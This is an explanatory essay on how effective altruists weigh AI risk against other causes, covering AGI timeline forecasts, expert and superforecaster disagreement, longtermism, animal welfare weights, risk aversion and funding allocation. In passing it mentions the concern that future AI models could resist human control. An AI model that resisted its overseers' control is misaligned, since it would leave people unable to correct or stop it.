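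The two groups based their forecasts on different comparisons. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about what to make of this. One suggested that the concerned group made long arguments out of need rather than fondness. Nobody has ever built AGI, so a sceptic can simply point to history, while anyone who expects a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another reader accepted this explanation but thought that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. To this reader, failing to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records was a very bad sign for the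 argument, especially as AI safety workers have more to lose by giving it up. They would be among the most important people in history if they were right, whereas a superforecaster could accept a risk of 2 or 3 per cent without losing much personally.

That criticism counts more against a confident forecast of doom than a modest one. Most inventions have not threatened humanity, but very few could have outperformed people at almost all mental work, so the historical record is a weak guide to the dangers of advanced AI.

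A single percentage can also hide how little anyone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die with a star on one face and three other faces that might have stars. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. Someone who reports only one number leaves out the uncertainty about the die. Similarly, a forecaster who says 5 per cent might mean that the evidence points to about 5 per cent, or that it allows almost anything. But a donor still has to divide a budget, and can't decide how from the range alone.

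### Forecasts of arrival in 2026

The institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between April 20 and May 11 this year, it asked them when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

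In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' median estimates gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and a 20 per cent chance by 2039, so "Experts expect AGI in 2050" overstates the forecast. It is also somewhat unclear what the forecast covers, because a footnote to the same results describes AGI differently, as AI that beats the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

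Experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* estimated what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The average estimate was 23 per cent, which *Introducing LEAP* originally reported as a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. An expert who thought rapid progress impossible could still have given that answer if they expected 23 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid". Forum users pointed out the error in November 2025 and the institute corrected it. For the AGI question, panelists give a probability directly, which avoids this mistake, though their answers still depend on what other panelists will accept as AGI.

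The AI Futures Project forecasts much shorter timelines. It is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its main milestone, well short of AGI, is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their dates for AI that at least equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier. During 2025, both had moved their AGI dates later, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026).

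The group's next update made the dates slightly earlier again. The AI Futures Project now prefers to forecast from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work, and assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

*months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]*

Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, 20 at the milestone and a doubling time of five months. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. In a study, METR measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, but it thinks the figure is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With the other numbers unchanged, the wait is about 33 months starting from 1.2 and about 44 starting from 1.04. So the starting point, which researchers can at least try to measure, changes the wait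 by nearly two years. The formula also assumes that the doubling continues, which nobody can measure in advance.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050 | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
| LEAP superforecasters | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2047 | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
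| Kokotajlo, April | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 | Unclear whether it allows for deliberate slowdowns |
| Lifland, April | Automated Coder | Median mid-2030 | Unclear whether it allows for deliberate slowdowns |
| Brendan Halstead, later update | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Progress is as fast as technically feasible |

The group's forecasts now assume no government intervention or other deliberate slowdown. Someone who expects governments or companies to hold AI back could therefore accept every number in the group's model and still expect the milestone years later.

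### What faster progress says about the danger

Progress over the past two years has settled one dispute fairly clearly. AI systems can now complete much longer programming jobs than before. METR measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the software tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. When the LEAP survey opened on April 20, the longest horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8 METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, so the forecast was nearly met with more than seven months of the year left.

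AI Futures compared events with its scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that the world was moving at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. The test is lenient, since the group wrote the scenario and chose the measures. The group also admits that some predictions were wrong, including one that China would merge its AI projects by the middle of this year. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress has stalled.

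These results are more direct evidence about when advanced AI will come than about the chance of catastrophe. An AI's success at a three-hour programming task does not show what goals it has or whether people could keep control of a much more capable AI.

Faster progress may still raise the danger by leaving people less time to prepare. The LEAP panel considered this between May 19 and June 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives forecasts for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the people alive within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

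| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

This catastrophe is much broader than extinction, so the 10 per cent does not mean that experts now agree with the concerned group's forecast from 2023. But the fivefold difference in risk by 2100 between the slow and rapid scenarios is large. Suppose these are the only two possibilities. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 20 per cent likely should then put the risk at 3.6 per cent. If new results double that probability to 40 per cent, the estimated risk rises to 5.2 per cent, an increase of less than half.

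Some of this year's evidence concerns how society will respond. Anthropic chose to hold Mythos back from general release, and on June 12 the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Before that order, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The order does not count towards that forecast because the two models had already been released. Still, it should make anyone who expects governments to act only after a disaster a little less sure of that. But the concerned group worries most about models that resist control, and controlling such a model is far harder than restricting access to one.

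The panel was less divided about smaller disasters. The median expert saw a 62 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster a 70 per cent chance, that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing at least $100 billion of damage. The public's median was 35 per cent. A person can therefore expect serious harm from AI and still think it very unlikely to end civilisation.

### The case against expecting AGI soon

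Some effective altruists think the movement has badly overestimated how close AGI is. One long-standing member wrote on the forum in 2025 that the chance of AGI before 2030 was well below 0.1 per cent and expected the movement to lose credibility over the next five years as a result.

The best argument on this side separates skills from general intelligence. A computer that could not play chess would be a long way from AGI, but IBM's Deep Blue played chess at the highest level in the 1990s, and AGI did not follow. Failing a test of skill is strong evidence that a machine lacks general intelligence, but passing is much weaker evidence that the machine has it. The same may be true of today's language models, which acquire most of their skills in training, before anyone uses them, whereas a new employee keeps learning at work. On this view, a model could pass hundreds of tests and still fail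 at an ordinary job that changed from month to month.

The sceptics also say that AI has advanced far less in vision and in several basic research problems than in language. They cite a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76 per cent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. They argue that investors are paying for better office software and customer service, not betting on AGI. If even these products fall short of investors' hopes, the boom in AI investment is a bubble.

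In the replies, other effective altruists mostly objected that these claims were too confident. Someone who calls an event "unlikely" may still give it a 10 per cent chance, and many effective altruists think 10 per cent is plenty to justify work on AI safety. One replied that the survey did not show that most respondents would put the chance as high as 10 per cent. Another doubted that a 10 per cent chance this decade settled the matter, since the right level of spending also depends on the chance of AGI in later decades and the danger from nuclear war and other catastrophes. A third distinguished people who are sure AGI is imminent from people who work on AI because even a small chance of it matters so much. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* belonged with the cautious group, and cited an estimate of an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

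The sceptics are right that METR's time horizons cover software tasks, so a rising horizon shows little about jobs in which people learn as they go. But the chess comparison is weaker than it was, because Deep Blue's one skill was no use for building a better Deep Blue, while programming is a large part of AI research. If models with fixed skills can do enough of that research, they may help people build the more flexible kind of AI that the sceptics say is missing. It is still unclear whether they can, because the Automated Coder is a milestone in programming, and research also requires judgement about which experiments to run.

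The financial argument has held up less well so far. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion in February, nine months after its release, and Anthropic's total revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. Those sales show that customers find the tools valuable, but not that AGI is near or that revenue will ever justify what companies are spending on computers. There could still be a crash like the one in internet shares in 2000, after which internet use kept growing. A crash would probably delay AGI if it cut the supply of computing power, but it would not show that current methods cannot produce AGI.

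This evidence makes a figure below 0.1 per cent very hard to defend, though it doesn't refute the sceptics' view of current methods. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress after 2022, and a forecast that low leaves almost no room for repeating that mistake.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Phib counted agreement among AI safety workers as weak evidence, because people who are already worried choose the field. How weak it is depends on how they came to agree.

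Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments carefully, 100 find them convincing, and those 100 take jobs in AI safety. A survey of the field would find unanimous support for arguments that 90 per cent of careful readers had rejected. Agreement can also mislead when people copy each other's opinions. If ten people judge a claim independently, and each person's agreement doubles the odds that it is true, their agreement multiplies the odds by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. If nine of them copied the first person's opinion, the odds only double.

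MacAskill wrote in 2023 that he had felt what seemed like social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. His biggest worry about his own views was that he might have formed very different ones among different people. He thought the pressure was hard to avoid in a group that tries both to find out what is true and to change the world. He wrote that a person who thinks the end of the world is close sees someone who disagrees as "at best useless and at worst harmful". He was particularly concerned about local groups, because organisers can count new AI safety researchers more easily than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

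He also thought that leading researchers were often less certain than the atmosphere around them suggested, and that most people at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute were fairly sceptical of existential risk from AI. This is one insider's impression, but he had little to gain from casting doubt on beliefs he partly shared. As a remedy, he proposed in the same comment that AI safety have its own movement.

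Another forum user, after several years around AI safety, described how such beliefs might reinforce themselves. People who feel that AGI is close and dangerous are the most eager to join the field. As they become senior, they set the research agenda and award grants to work that fits their outlook, which attracts more people like them. They read each new test result as a sign of approaching danger, although it would alarm only someone who already shared their assumptions. The writer admitted that this account rested on impressions. A reader who had met a wider range of AI safety researchers at a conference found them cautious and also concerned about war, inequality and climate change. The writer agreed that the description applied only to effective altruists in the field.

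Experts in every field select themselves. People who think earthquakes are unimportant rarely become seismologists, and nobody dismisses seismology for that reason. How people came to a belief also doesn't show that it is false. But seismologists can check their work against many earthquakes, whereas AI safety researchers can check their claims about current models but not yet their forecasts of extinction. Their agreement therefore deserves more weight on how current models behave than on whether future models will cause extinction.

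AI researchers outside the safety field are also imperfect judges of the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about a catastrophe. Because the survey questioned everyone only once, it can't show whether learning the arguments makes people worry or whether worried people are more likely to learn them.

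A better test is to ask the same outsiders again as evidence arrives, so that a change in who answers cannot explain the result. LEAP asked 264 experts and superforecasters in the summer of 2025, and again this spring, how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The changes are modest, and they concern AI's importance, which could be good or bad. The sceptics of 2023 hardly changed their views on the danger itself after a median of 80 hours of work, but they answered before any of the AI models of the past two years existed.

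## Disagreement about values, risk-taking and whether the work helps

Two people can accept the same forecast about AI and still put different causes first. Suppose Amara and Ben both see a 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century. In weighing that risk, Amara counts everyone who would be born later if humanity survived, while Ben counts only people alive today. Unlike Amara, Ben cares about the suffering of hens. He also dislikes long shots and doubts that another million dollars would make AI any safer. Amara will probably give to AI safety and Ben to bed nets or animal charities, and a better forecast would do little to settle their argument.

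### The weight of future people

The best-known argument on Amara's side starts from how early in history people may be living. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) point out in *The case for strong longtermism* that recorded history covers about 5,000 years. Humanity has more than 200,000 years left if it lasts as long as a typical mammal species, and the Earth could stay habitable for a billion years. At 100 million births a year, fewer than today, 20 trillion people would be born over 200,000 years, 2,500 times as many as are alive now.

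If all future people count equally, AI safety work has to reduce the risk only very slightly to match malaria work. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and we count only people alive today, $1 million has to remove one part in 4 million of the risk to match malaria work that saves 200 lives. Counting 20 trillion future people as well, it has to remove only about one part in 10 billion. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, one part in 100 million is still enough. So the hundredfold disagreement about the size of the risk, which can decide the matter for Ben, may hardly affect Amara's ranking.

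Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that what matters most about anything people do now is how it affects the far future. Elliott Thornley's *Summary* of their paper separates a claim about the value of actions from a claim about what people should do. Someone could accept the claim about value and still think they owe more to people they can help now. In public, MacAskill prefers the weaker claim that protecting future generations should be a key priority of our time, though not necessarily *the* key priority.

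Ben's attitude is close to what philosophers call a person-affecting view. On the simplest version, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, and a person who never exists misses nothing. On this view, extinction would be terrible because 8 billion people would die, but the absence of later generations would not make it worse. Karnofsky has some sympathy with this. In *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, he reported "very mixed feelings" about treating an extra good life as equal to a premature death prevented. He still thought the risks from AI were worth working on because he believed they were very large and very neglected, but he was less sure he would say so if they were tiny.

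Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures forecasters, finds it odd to care only about people alive today. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), he asked why someone who doesn't care about future people should care equally about people who live far away today. A possible answer is that caring as much about far-future people as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful, as the philosopher Stefan Riedener argues in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*. He still thinks it plausible that people should do much more for the far future than they do now.

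The date of a catastrophe also matters on a person-affecting view. Most of today's adults will have died of other causes by 2090, so an AI disaster then would kill far fewer people who are alive today than one in 2035. A reader raised this objection to Lifland's estimates of the cost of saving a present life, because the estimates used today's entire population for risks spread over a century.

The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the longtermist sum from another direction. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that a high level of existential risk makes it less valuable to reduce the risk, because humanity is then likely to perish of something else soon afterwards. A simple model shows how. If humanity faces the same risk *r* of extinction in every century, the number of further centuries it can expect after surviving this one is:

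*expected further centuries = (1 − r) ÷ r*

At a risk of 10 per cent a century, humanity's expected future is nine centuries, compared with the typical mammal's 2,000 centuries (200,000 years). At 100 million births a year, nine centuries would bring 90 billion people, about 11 times the present population, while 2,000 centuries would bring 2,500 times. Amara would still have more reason than Ben to prevent extinction, but the far future would no longer outweigh every other consideration.

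Longtermists can escape this result if the danger is temporary, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk fell to 0.1 per cent per century after this century, survivors could expect another 999 centuries. *High risk, low reward* concludes that the evidence for the hypothesis is weak. People who worry about AI have a reason to believe it, since a powerful, trustworthy AI might protect people from pandemics and wars. But a longtermist who relies on this reason has to defend a forecast about AI as well as the claim that the future is long.

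Another reply is that the long-run risk could be very low, and that nobody knows enough to rule this out. *Extinction risk and longtermism* discusses the economist Nicholas Stern's annual risk of 0.1 per cent, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, suggests is at least ten times too high. Humanity can expect to last 1,000 years at Stern's rate and 10,000 years at a rate ten times lower. Someone who finds the two equally credible should expect 5,500 years, because the lower rate contributes most of the average. The same reasoning favours longtermists whenever a credible estimate implies a very long future. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that three common errors inflate such calculations, and that correcting them might threaten the case for putting existential risk first.

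### The weight of animals

For people who care mainly about the present, the value of a hen's life can matter more than any forecast. Karnofsky set out the arithmetic in a statement of how Open Philanthropy divided its money. Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification*, took the cost of saving a year of human life with nets as about $100. He estimated that campaigns to make companies give up eggs from caged hens spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years that are 25 per cent better, then:

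*200 hens × 2 years × 0.25 = 100 hen-years of benefit per dollar*

So $100 buys either one year of human life through nets or the equivalent of 10,000 years of hen life through the campaigns. Nets are the better purchase only for someone who values a year of hen life at less than a ten-thousandth of a year of human life. The campaigns are still 100 times better if a person's year is worth 100 times as much as a hen's, but they do no good if hens don't matter at all. Karnofsky thought the true value was unlikely to fall in the narrow range where the two are about equally good.

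Rethink Priorities has tried to replace intuition with estimates of animals' welfare ranges. An animal's welfare range is the distance between the worst and best experiences it can have, compared with a human's. Laura Duffy's model in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023) gives hens about a 90 per cent chance of being sentient and, if they are, an average welfare range of 0.29, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 1. On these figures, cage-free campaigns prevent more than ten times as much suffering per dollar as the Against Malaria Foundation. If the welfare range is only 0.01 to 0.04, the campaigns probably still prevent more suffering per dollar, but less than ten times as much.

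These numbers are only as reliable as the method behind them, which cannot be checked against hens' own reports. Karnofsky was uneasy about basing a budget on such guesses. Someone who sees a 10 per cent chance that a hen counts for a tenth as much as a person would give the hen an expected value of 1 per cent of a person's, which would make the campaigns 100 times better than nets. But Karnofsky thought most of the numbers in this kind of calculation were poorly grounded. He also saw no agreed way to average over moral theories as one averages over possible facts. A person who denies that animals have any moral standing is rejecting the comparison itself rather than giving a hen's life a low value.

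But donors who refuse to choose a number still have to choose between charities. Anyone who buys nets to do the most good is acting as if hens count for almost nothing or the estimates for the campaigns are badly wrong.

The value placed on animals can also change how AI safety compares with other causes. Counting only present lives, Lifland estimated that it cost $375 to save a life by reducing AI risk, and $450 to do as much good through animal welfare work. Doubling a hen's moral weight would halve the animal welfare figure, making it the cheaper option. In a reply to him, Scott Alexander asked whether the estimate of how bad AI risk is took into account that an AI catastrophe could end all animal suffering and pleasure. He thought this might make extinction seem much worse, or even good. He was not recommending extinction, but raised this as one of a dozen "annoying questions" that such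 calculations leave out, and people who want to add up all suffering need an answer to it.

### Small chances of enormous benefits

Few people who work on AI safety think the danger itself is a one-in-a-million affair. The tiny number is the chance that one donor's money prevents the catastrophe. A donor might face this choice:

- save 200 people for certain, or
- take a 1-in-10-million chance of saving all 8 billion people alive, and otherwise save nobody.

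The gamble saves 800 people on average, four times as many as the safe option. Anyone who maximizes expected value would take it, although it fails 9,999,999 times out of 10 million.

Some people ignore chances below a certain size. With a cut-off of one in a million, they would treat the gamble as worthless and choose the safe option. But many donors may face the same choice. If 100,000 of them choose the safe option, they save 20 million people. If their separate chances would have added up, they also give up a 1 per cent chance of saving everyone, which is worth 80 million lives on average. None of them would have ignored a 1 per cent chance of saving the world. Whether the chance is too small to count therefore depends on whether one considers a single donor or all of them together.

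Others count small chances but give them less than their full weight. One way is to square the probability of the better result. A 50 per cent chance then counts as 25 per cent, and the gamble is worth less than a ten-thousandth of a life. A much milder adjustment also reverses the ranking. Raising the probability to the power of 1.1 makes a 50 per cent chance count as about 47 per cent, but it cuts the gamble's value from 800 lives to about 160.

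The answer changes if the donor is worried about the state of the world rather than whether their own gift achieves anything. With a 10 per cent risk of extinction, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of survival, and the gift raises that chance by one ten-millionth. Squaring the chance of survival before and after the gift makes the increase 1.8 times as large, so the gamble counts as 1,440 lives and beats the safe option by even more. People who say they are cautious about risk may mean either kind of caution, and the two favour different causes.

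Duffy's model quantifies this for real and hypothetical projects. The hypothetical ones include "risky" projects to reduce existential risk, which could do a great deal of good but might easily backfire, and "cautious" ones, which have smaller benefits and less chance of harm. Duffy scored each project in powers of ten, so a score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of good per $1,000, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between columns, so the scores are best compared within each column.

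| Project | No risk aversion | Dislikes having no effect or doing harm | Strongly dislikes unknown odds | Gives extra weight to the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential-risk project, effects last 10,000–100,000 years | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Cautious existential-risk project, same period | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| Risky existential-risk project, effects last 100–1,000 years | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
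| Cautious existential-risk project, same period | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A person with no risk aversion would value a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people the same as saving ten for certain. According to Rethink Priorities, someone who would give up the certain ten only for at least a 3 per cent chance of saving the 1,000 would probably turn down every existential-risk project in the model. A person needs only this modest caution to prefer nets, even though existential-risk projects scored up to 10,000 times better.

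The scores fall below zero because the projects can do harm. If they could only waste money, caution would shrink their value towards zero but never below it. Duffy warns that many of the inputs are guesses, that the results hold only for small sums, and that she did not model how returns fall as spending rises. Even the shorter-lived projects get credit for 100 to 1,000 years of effects, so Ben would need still lower figures. The table shows that attitudes to risk can change how causes rank, but it is a much weaker guide to what any charity achieves.

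There is a strong case against being cautious on other people's behalf. *Donating to high risk high reward charities* compares donating with buying doughnuts. A buyer enjoys the third doughnut less than the first, so one doughnut for certain is better than a one-in-three chance of three. But when a donation helps three strangers, the third benefits as much as the first. The giver may feel better being certain of having helped, but that feeling doesn't benefit the people in need.

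*Better difference-making views* argues that a person who gives extra weight to causing harm may end up doing nothing, because almost any project might backfire. Rethink Priorities has since decided to use other decision rules alongside expected value, and to look for work that does well under most of them. Cage-free campaigns do, but the longest-lasting existential-risk projects can have by far the highest value or be far worse than nothing, depending on the rule.

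### Whether more money makes AI safer

Amara and Ben's last disagreement is about what the money would do. Lifland's $375 came from an estimate, already several years old in 2022, that an extra $100 million a year would cut AI risk by 1 per cent. He assumed that the spending would continue for 30 years, and took the total risk to be 10 per cent:

*$100 million × 30 ÷ (8 billion people × 10% × 1%) = $375 per life*

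The 1 per cent could mean a hundredth of the risk or a whole percentage point. Lifland assumed the first, and the second would have cut the cost to about $38. For engineered pandemics, a published estimate implied $104,000 per life. He thought this too pessimistic and used $1,000, partly because the same work would also prevent lesser pandemics. He said the figures could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100, which is enough to move AI safety from well ahead of nets to well behind them.

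Returns also fall as a field grows, because donors fund the best projects first. A reader of Lifland's post guessed that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk was very cost-effective, but that returns would be 10 to 100 times lower at the level of spending likely over the next few decades. Saving a life from AI would then cost between $3,750 and $37,500. GiveWell's recent average for saving a life with nets, $5,500, is within that range. Lifland was less sure that the easy work had been done, since AI safety was still a young field without settled methods. His best guess was that each doubling of spending reduces risk by about the same amount. On that assumption, the cost of saving a life rises in proportion to total spending, and it matches the cost with nets when total spending is about 15 times what it was at the time of the estimate.

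A donor in 2026 can use this to update the old estimate of $375. AI safety is much less neglected than when Karnofsky looked at the field in 2016, and AI companies now employ their own safety researchers. If spending has grown fivefold since the estimate, the figure rises to $1,875, which is still cheaper than nets. If spending has grown thirtyfold, it rises to $11,250.

However, the work needed may also have grown. Faster progress in AI leaves less time to solve the same problems, and a company's safety staff will tend to work on the products it is about to sell. AI safety could therefore receive far more money than before and still be neglected relative to the size of the problem.

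Money and people can be scarce at different times. Alexander mentioned in 2022 that charities working on the long-term future reported trouble finding new things to fund. If progress is limited mainly by a shortage of good researchers, another million dollars may achieve little, while another talented researcher achieves a lot. A software engineer and a retired donor with the same values might then reasonably choose different causes.

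More AI safety work could even raise the risk. Lifland was unsure whether past efforts, apart from building the field, had done more good than harm. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell, and the profits can pay for a more powerful model. The danger is greater for some projects than others. In Duffy's model, someone who dislikes unknown odds would still value cautious projects but would consider risky ones worse than doing nothing. A donor who is unsure whether the field as a whole raises or lowers the risk can look for projects that would be hard to misuse.

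### AI risk without longtermism

In early 2022 two writers argued that most of the philosophy was unnecessary. One of them, Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, doubted total utilitarianism and did not really think of himself as a longtermist. In *Post 45*, Nanda (2022) argued that a 1 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction in his lifetime, or a 0.1 per cent chance for engineered diseases, was enough to justify most of what effective altruists wanted people to do. He put the AI risk at 10 to 20 per cent. He suggested that introductions to effective altruism start with these risks and leave out the moral weight of future generations.

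Alexander (2022), in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*, made a similar case. He cited a forecast that gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031 and 50 per cent by 2052. He wrote that the danger for anyone under about 50 was that unaligned AI "might kill you and everyone you know". He granted that someone who cared only about the present might in theory rank causes differently. By his estimate, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse was worth about 7,000 lives, which GiveWell's charities could save for $30 million. But he thought that spending $30 million on the risk would probably reduce it by much more than one in a million.

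Lifland replied that this last step was not obvious. At the same rate, $3 billion would remove 0.01 percentage points of risk, and a proposed fund for reducing existential risk aimed to achieve the same reduction for $100 million to $1 billion. The rate Alexander expected to beat easily was therefore only three times worse than the fund's upper limit, a difference well within the error of such estimates. Alexander said he did not know how to weigh such rough numbers, and that what longtermism he had came down to a feeling that human extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with many billions of deaths.

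Alexander and Nanda show that a person can take AI risk seriously, and even put it first, without giving any weight to people who do not yet exist. Ben would still have to decide how much a hen matters and whether to accept a 1-in-10-million gamble, and to estimate what another million dollars would achieve. Nanda accepted that someone could agree with him about AI and still reasonably consider factory farming or global poverty a bigger problem. Leaving out future people also makes the other disagreements matter more, because counting 20 trillion future lives would put AI safety ahead even if the estimate of what the money does were much too high.

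In a reply to Alexander's post, MacAskill doubted that people with such different values would continue to agree. He thought new evidence or a large influx of money could lead them to disagree. He worried in particular that people who cared only about the present, after hearing how important AI was, might decide that the benefits to themselves outweighed the danger and try to build it faster.

Four years later Nick Bostrom, whose early work had helped to persuade the rationalists that existential risk came first, published calculations that lead in that direction. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive now. They have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence cured ageing, so that everyone kept the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a chance *x* that it kills everyone,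 lengthens the average life if:

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

By Bostrom's calculation, launching the AI is worthwhile at any risk below about 97 per cent, or below 33 per cent if it would add only 20 years to each life. He then considers waiting while researchers make AI safer, though 170,000 people die each day of the delay. In his basic model, the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the starting risk is very high and safety improves slowly.

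Someone who accepts this still has good reason to fund safety research. Each person alive has 1,400 years of life at stake, so removing one percentage point of risk is worth 14 years to each of them. But the model gives much less support to a long pause in AI development, which many people who fear extinction want.

The same formula would justify killing 97 per cent of humanity today so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, because it uses the average, which would be 42 years (3 per cent of 1,400). Most people would find that monstrous. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström called accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom left future generations for later work and did not claim to have found the best date all things considered. Still, his paper bears out MacAskill's warning that an argument from the interests of people alive today can lead to the opposite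 of what Alexander and Nanda wanted.

### Dividing the money between worldviews

In 2016, Karnofsky proposed that a large foundation act without settling these questions. He used "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, and "worldview diversification" for putting significant resources, not necessarily in equal shares, behind each worldview that the foundation finds highly plausible.

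Karnofsky began with the case against spreading grants across worldviews. If one worldview seems 10,000 times better than the rest, even a 1 per cent chance that it is right is enough to favour it. A foundation also has less reason than an investor to spread its bets, because it does not go bankrupt if its grants fail. The argument for spreading grants depends on real doubt about which worldview is best and sharply falling returns within each one. Karnofsky guessed that, in fields such as AI risk and farm animal welfare, ten times as much money might do only twice as much good.

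Suppose a foundation has ten equal pots of money to divide among ten worldviews. One pot does 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 unit in each of the other nine, and putting all ten pots into the best one only doubles the good done there. Concentrating then produces 10 units and spreading produces 5 + 9 = 14, so a foundation that cares only about expected value should diversify in this case. If the best worldview were 100 times as good as the others, concentrating would produce 200 units and spreading only 109. The two approaches break even when it is nine times as good.

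That limit is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's own comparison of hens and nets, in which the two values could differ by a factor of 100 or 10,000. He rejected the conclusion because he distrusted the calculation. Some people hold that the far future should come first even if the arguments for it are more than 99 per cent likely to be mistaken, because so much is at stake if they are right. Karnofsky thought intelligent, well-informed people had good enough reasons for rejecting each worldview that all the worldviews belonged in roughly the same range of expected value.

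Karnofsky also had an argument that doesn't depend on a common scale. Suppose people with different values must agree on rules for spending before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will also support the others' causes, up to the point where returns fall sharply. On his figures, the rich person would give up half of what they could achieve by their own values, and the others would gain far more. Diversifying also lets a foundation build expert staff in several fields, so it can move quickly if it changes its mind.

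Critics reply that this gives up good the foundation could have done. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* argues that, even under uncertainty, a funder should put everything into the cause with the highest expected value. The proof ignores falling returns, so it doesn't count against Karnofsky's ten pots, but it does count against any diversification beyond what falling returns can justify.

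Another objection is that fixed shares waste money even by the foundation's own standards. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, points out that separate budgets can imply inconsistent values, so the foundation misses improvements it could make with the same money. In an invented example, the last $1 million for nets saves 200 lives in both years, while the last $1 million for hens frees 200 million hens this year but only 100 million next year. Moving $1 million from nets to hens this year, and the same amount back next year, would save just as many people and free 100 million more hens. Sempere accepts that trading between the budgets could probably fix this, but he regards such fixes as hacks and suspects a deeper fault in the approach. A defender of the practice answered that a person can hold several value systems that do not fit together, in which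 case there may be no single exchange rate between them to discover.

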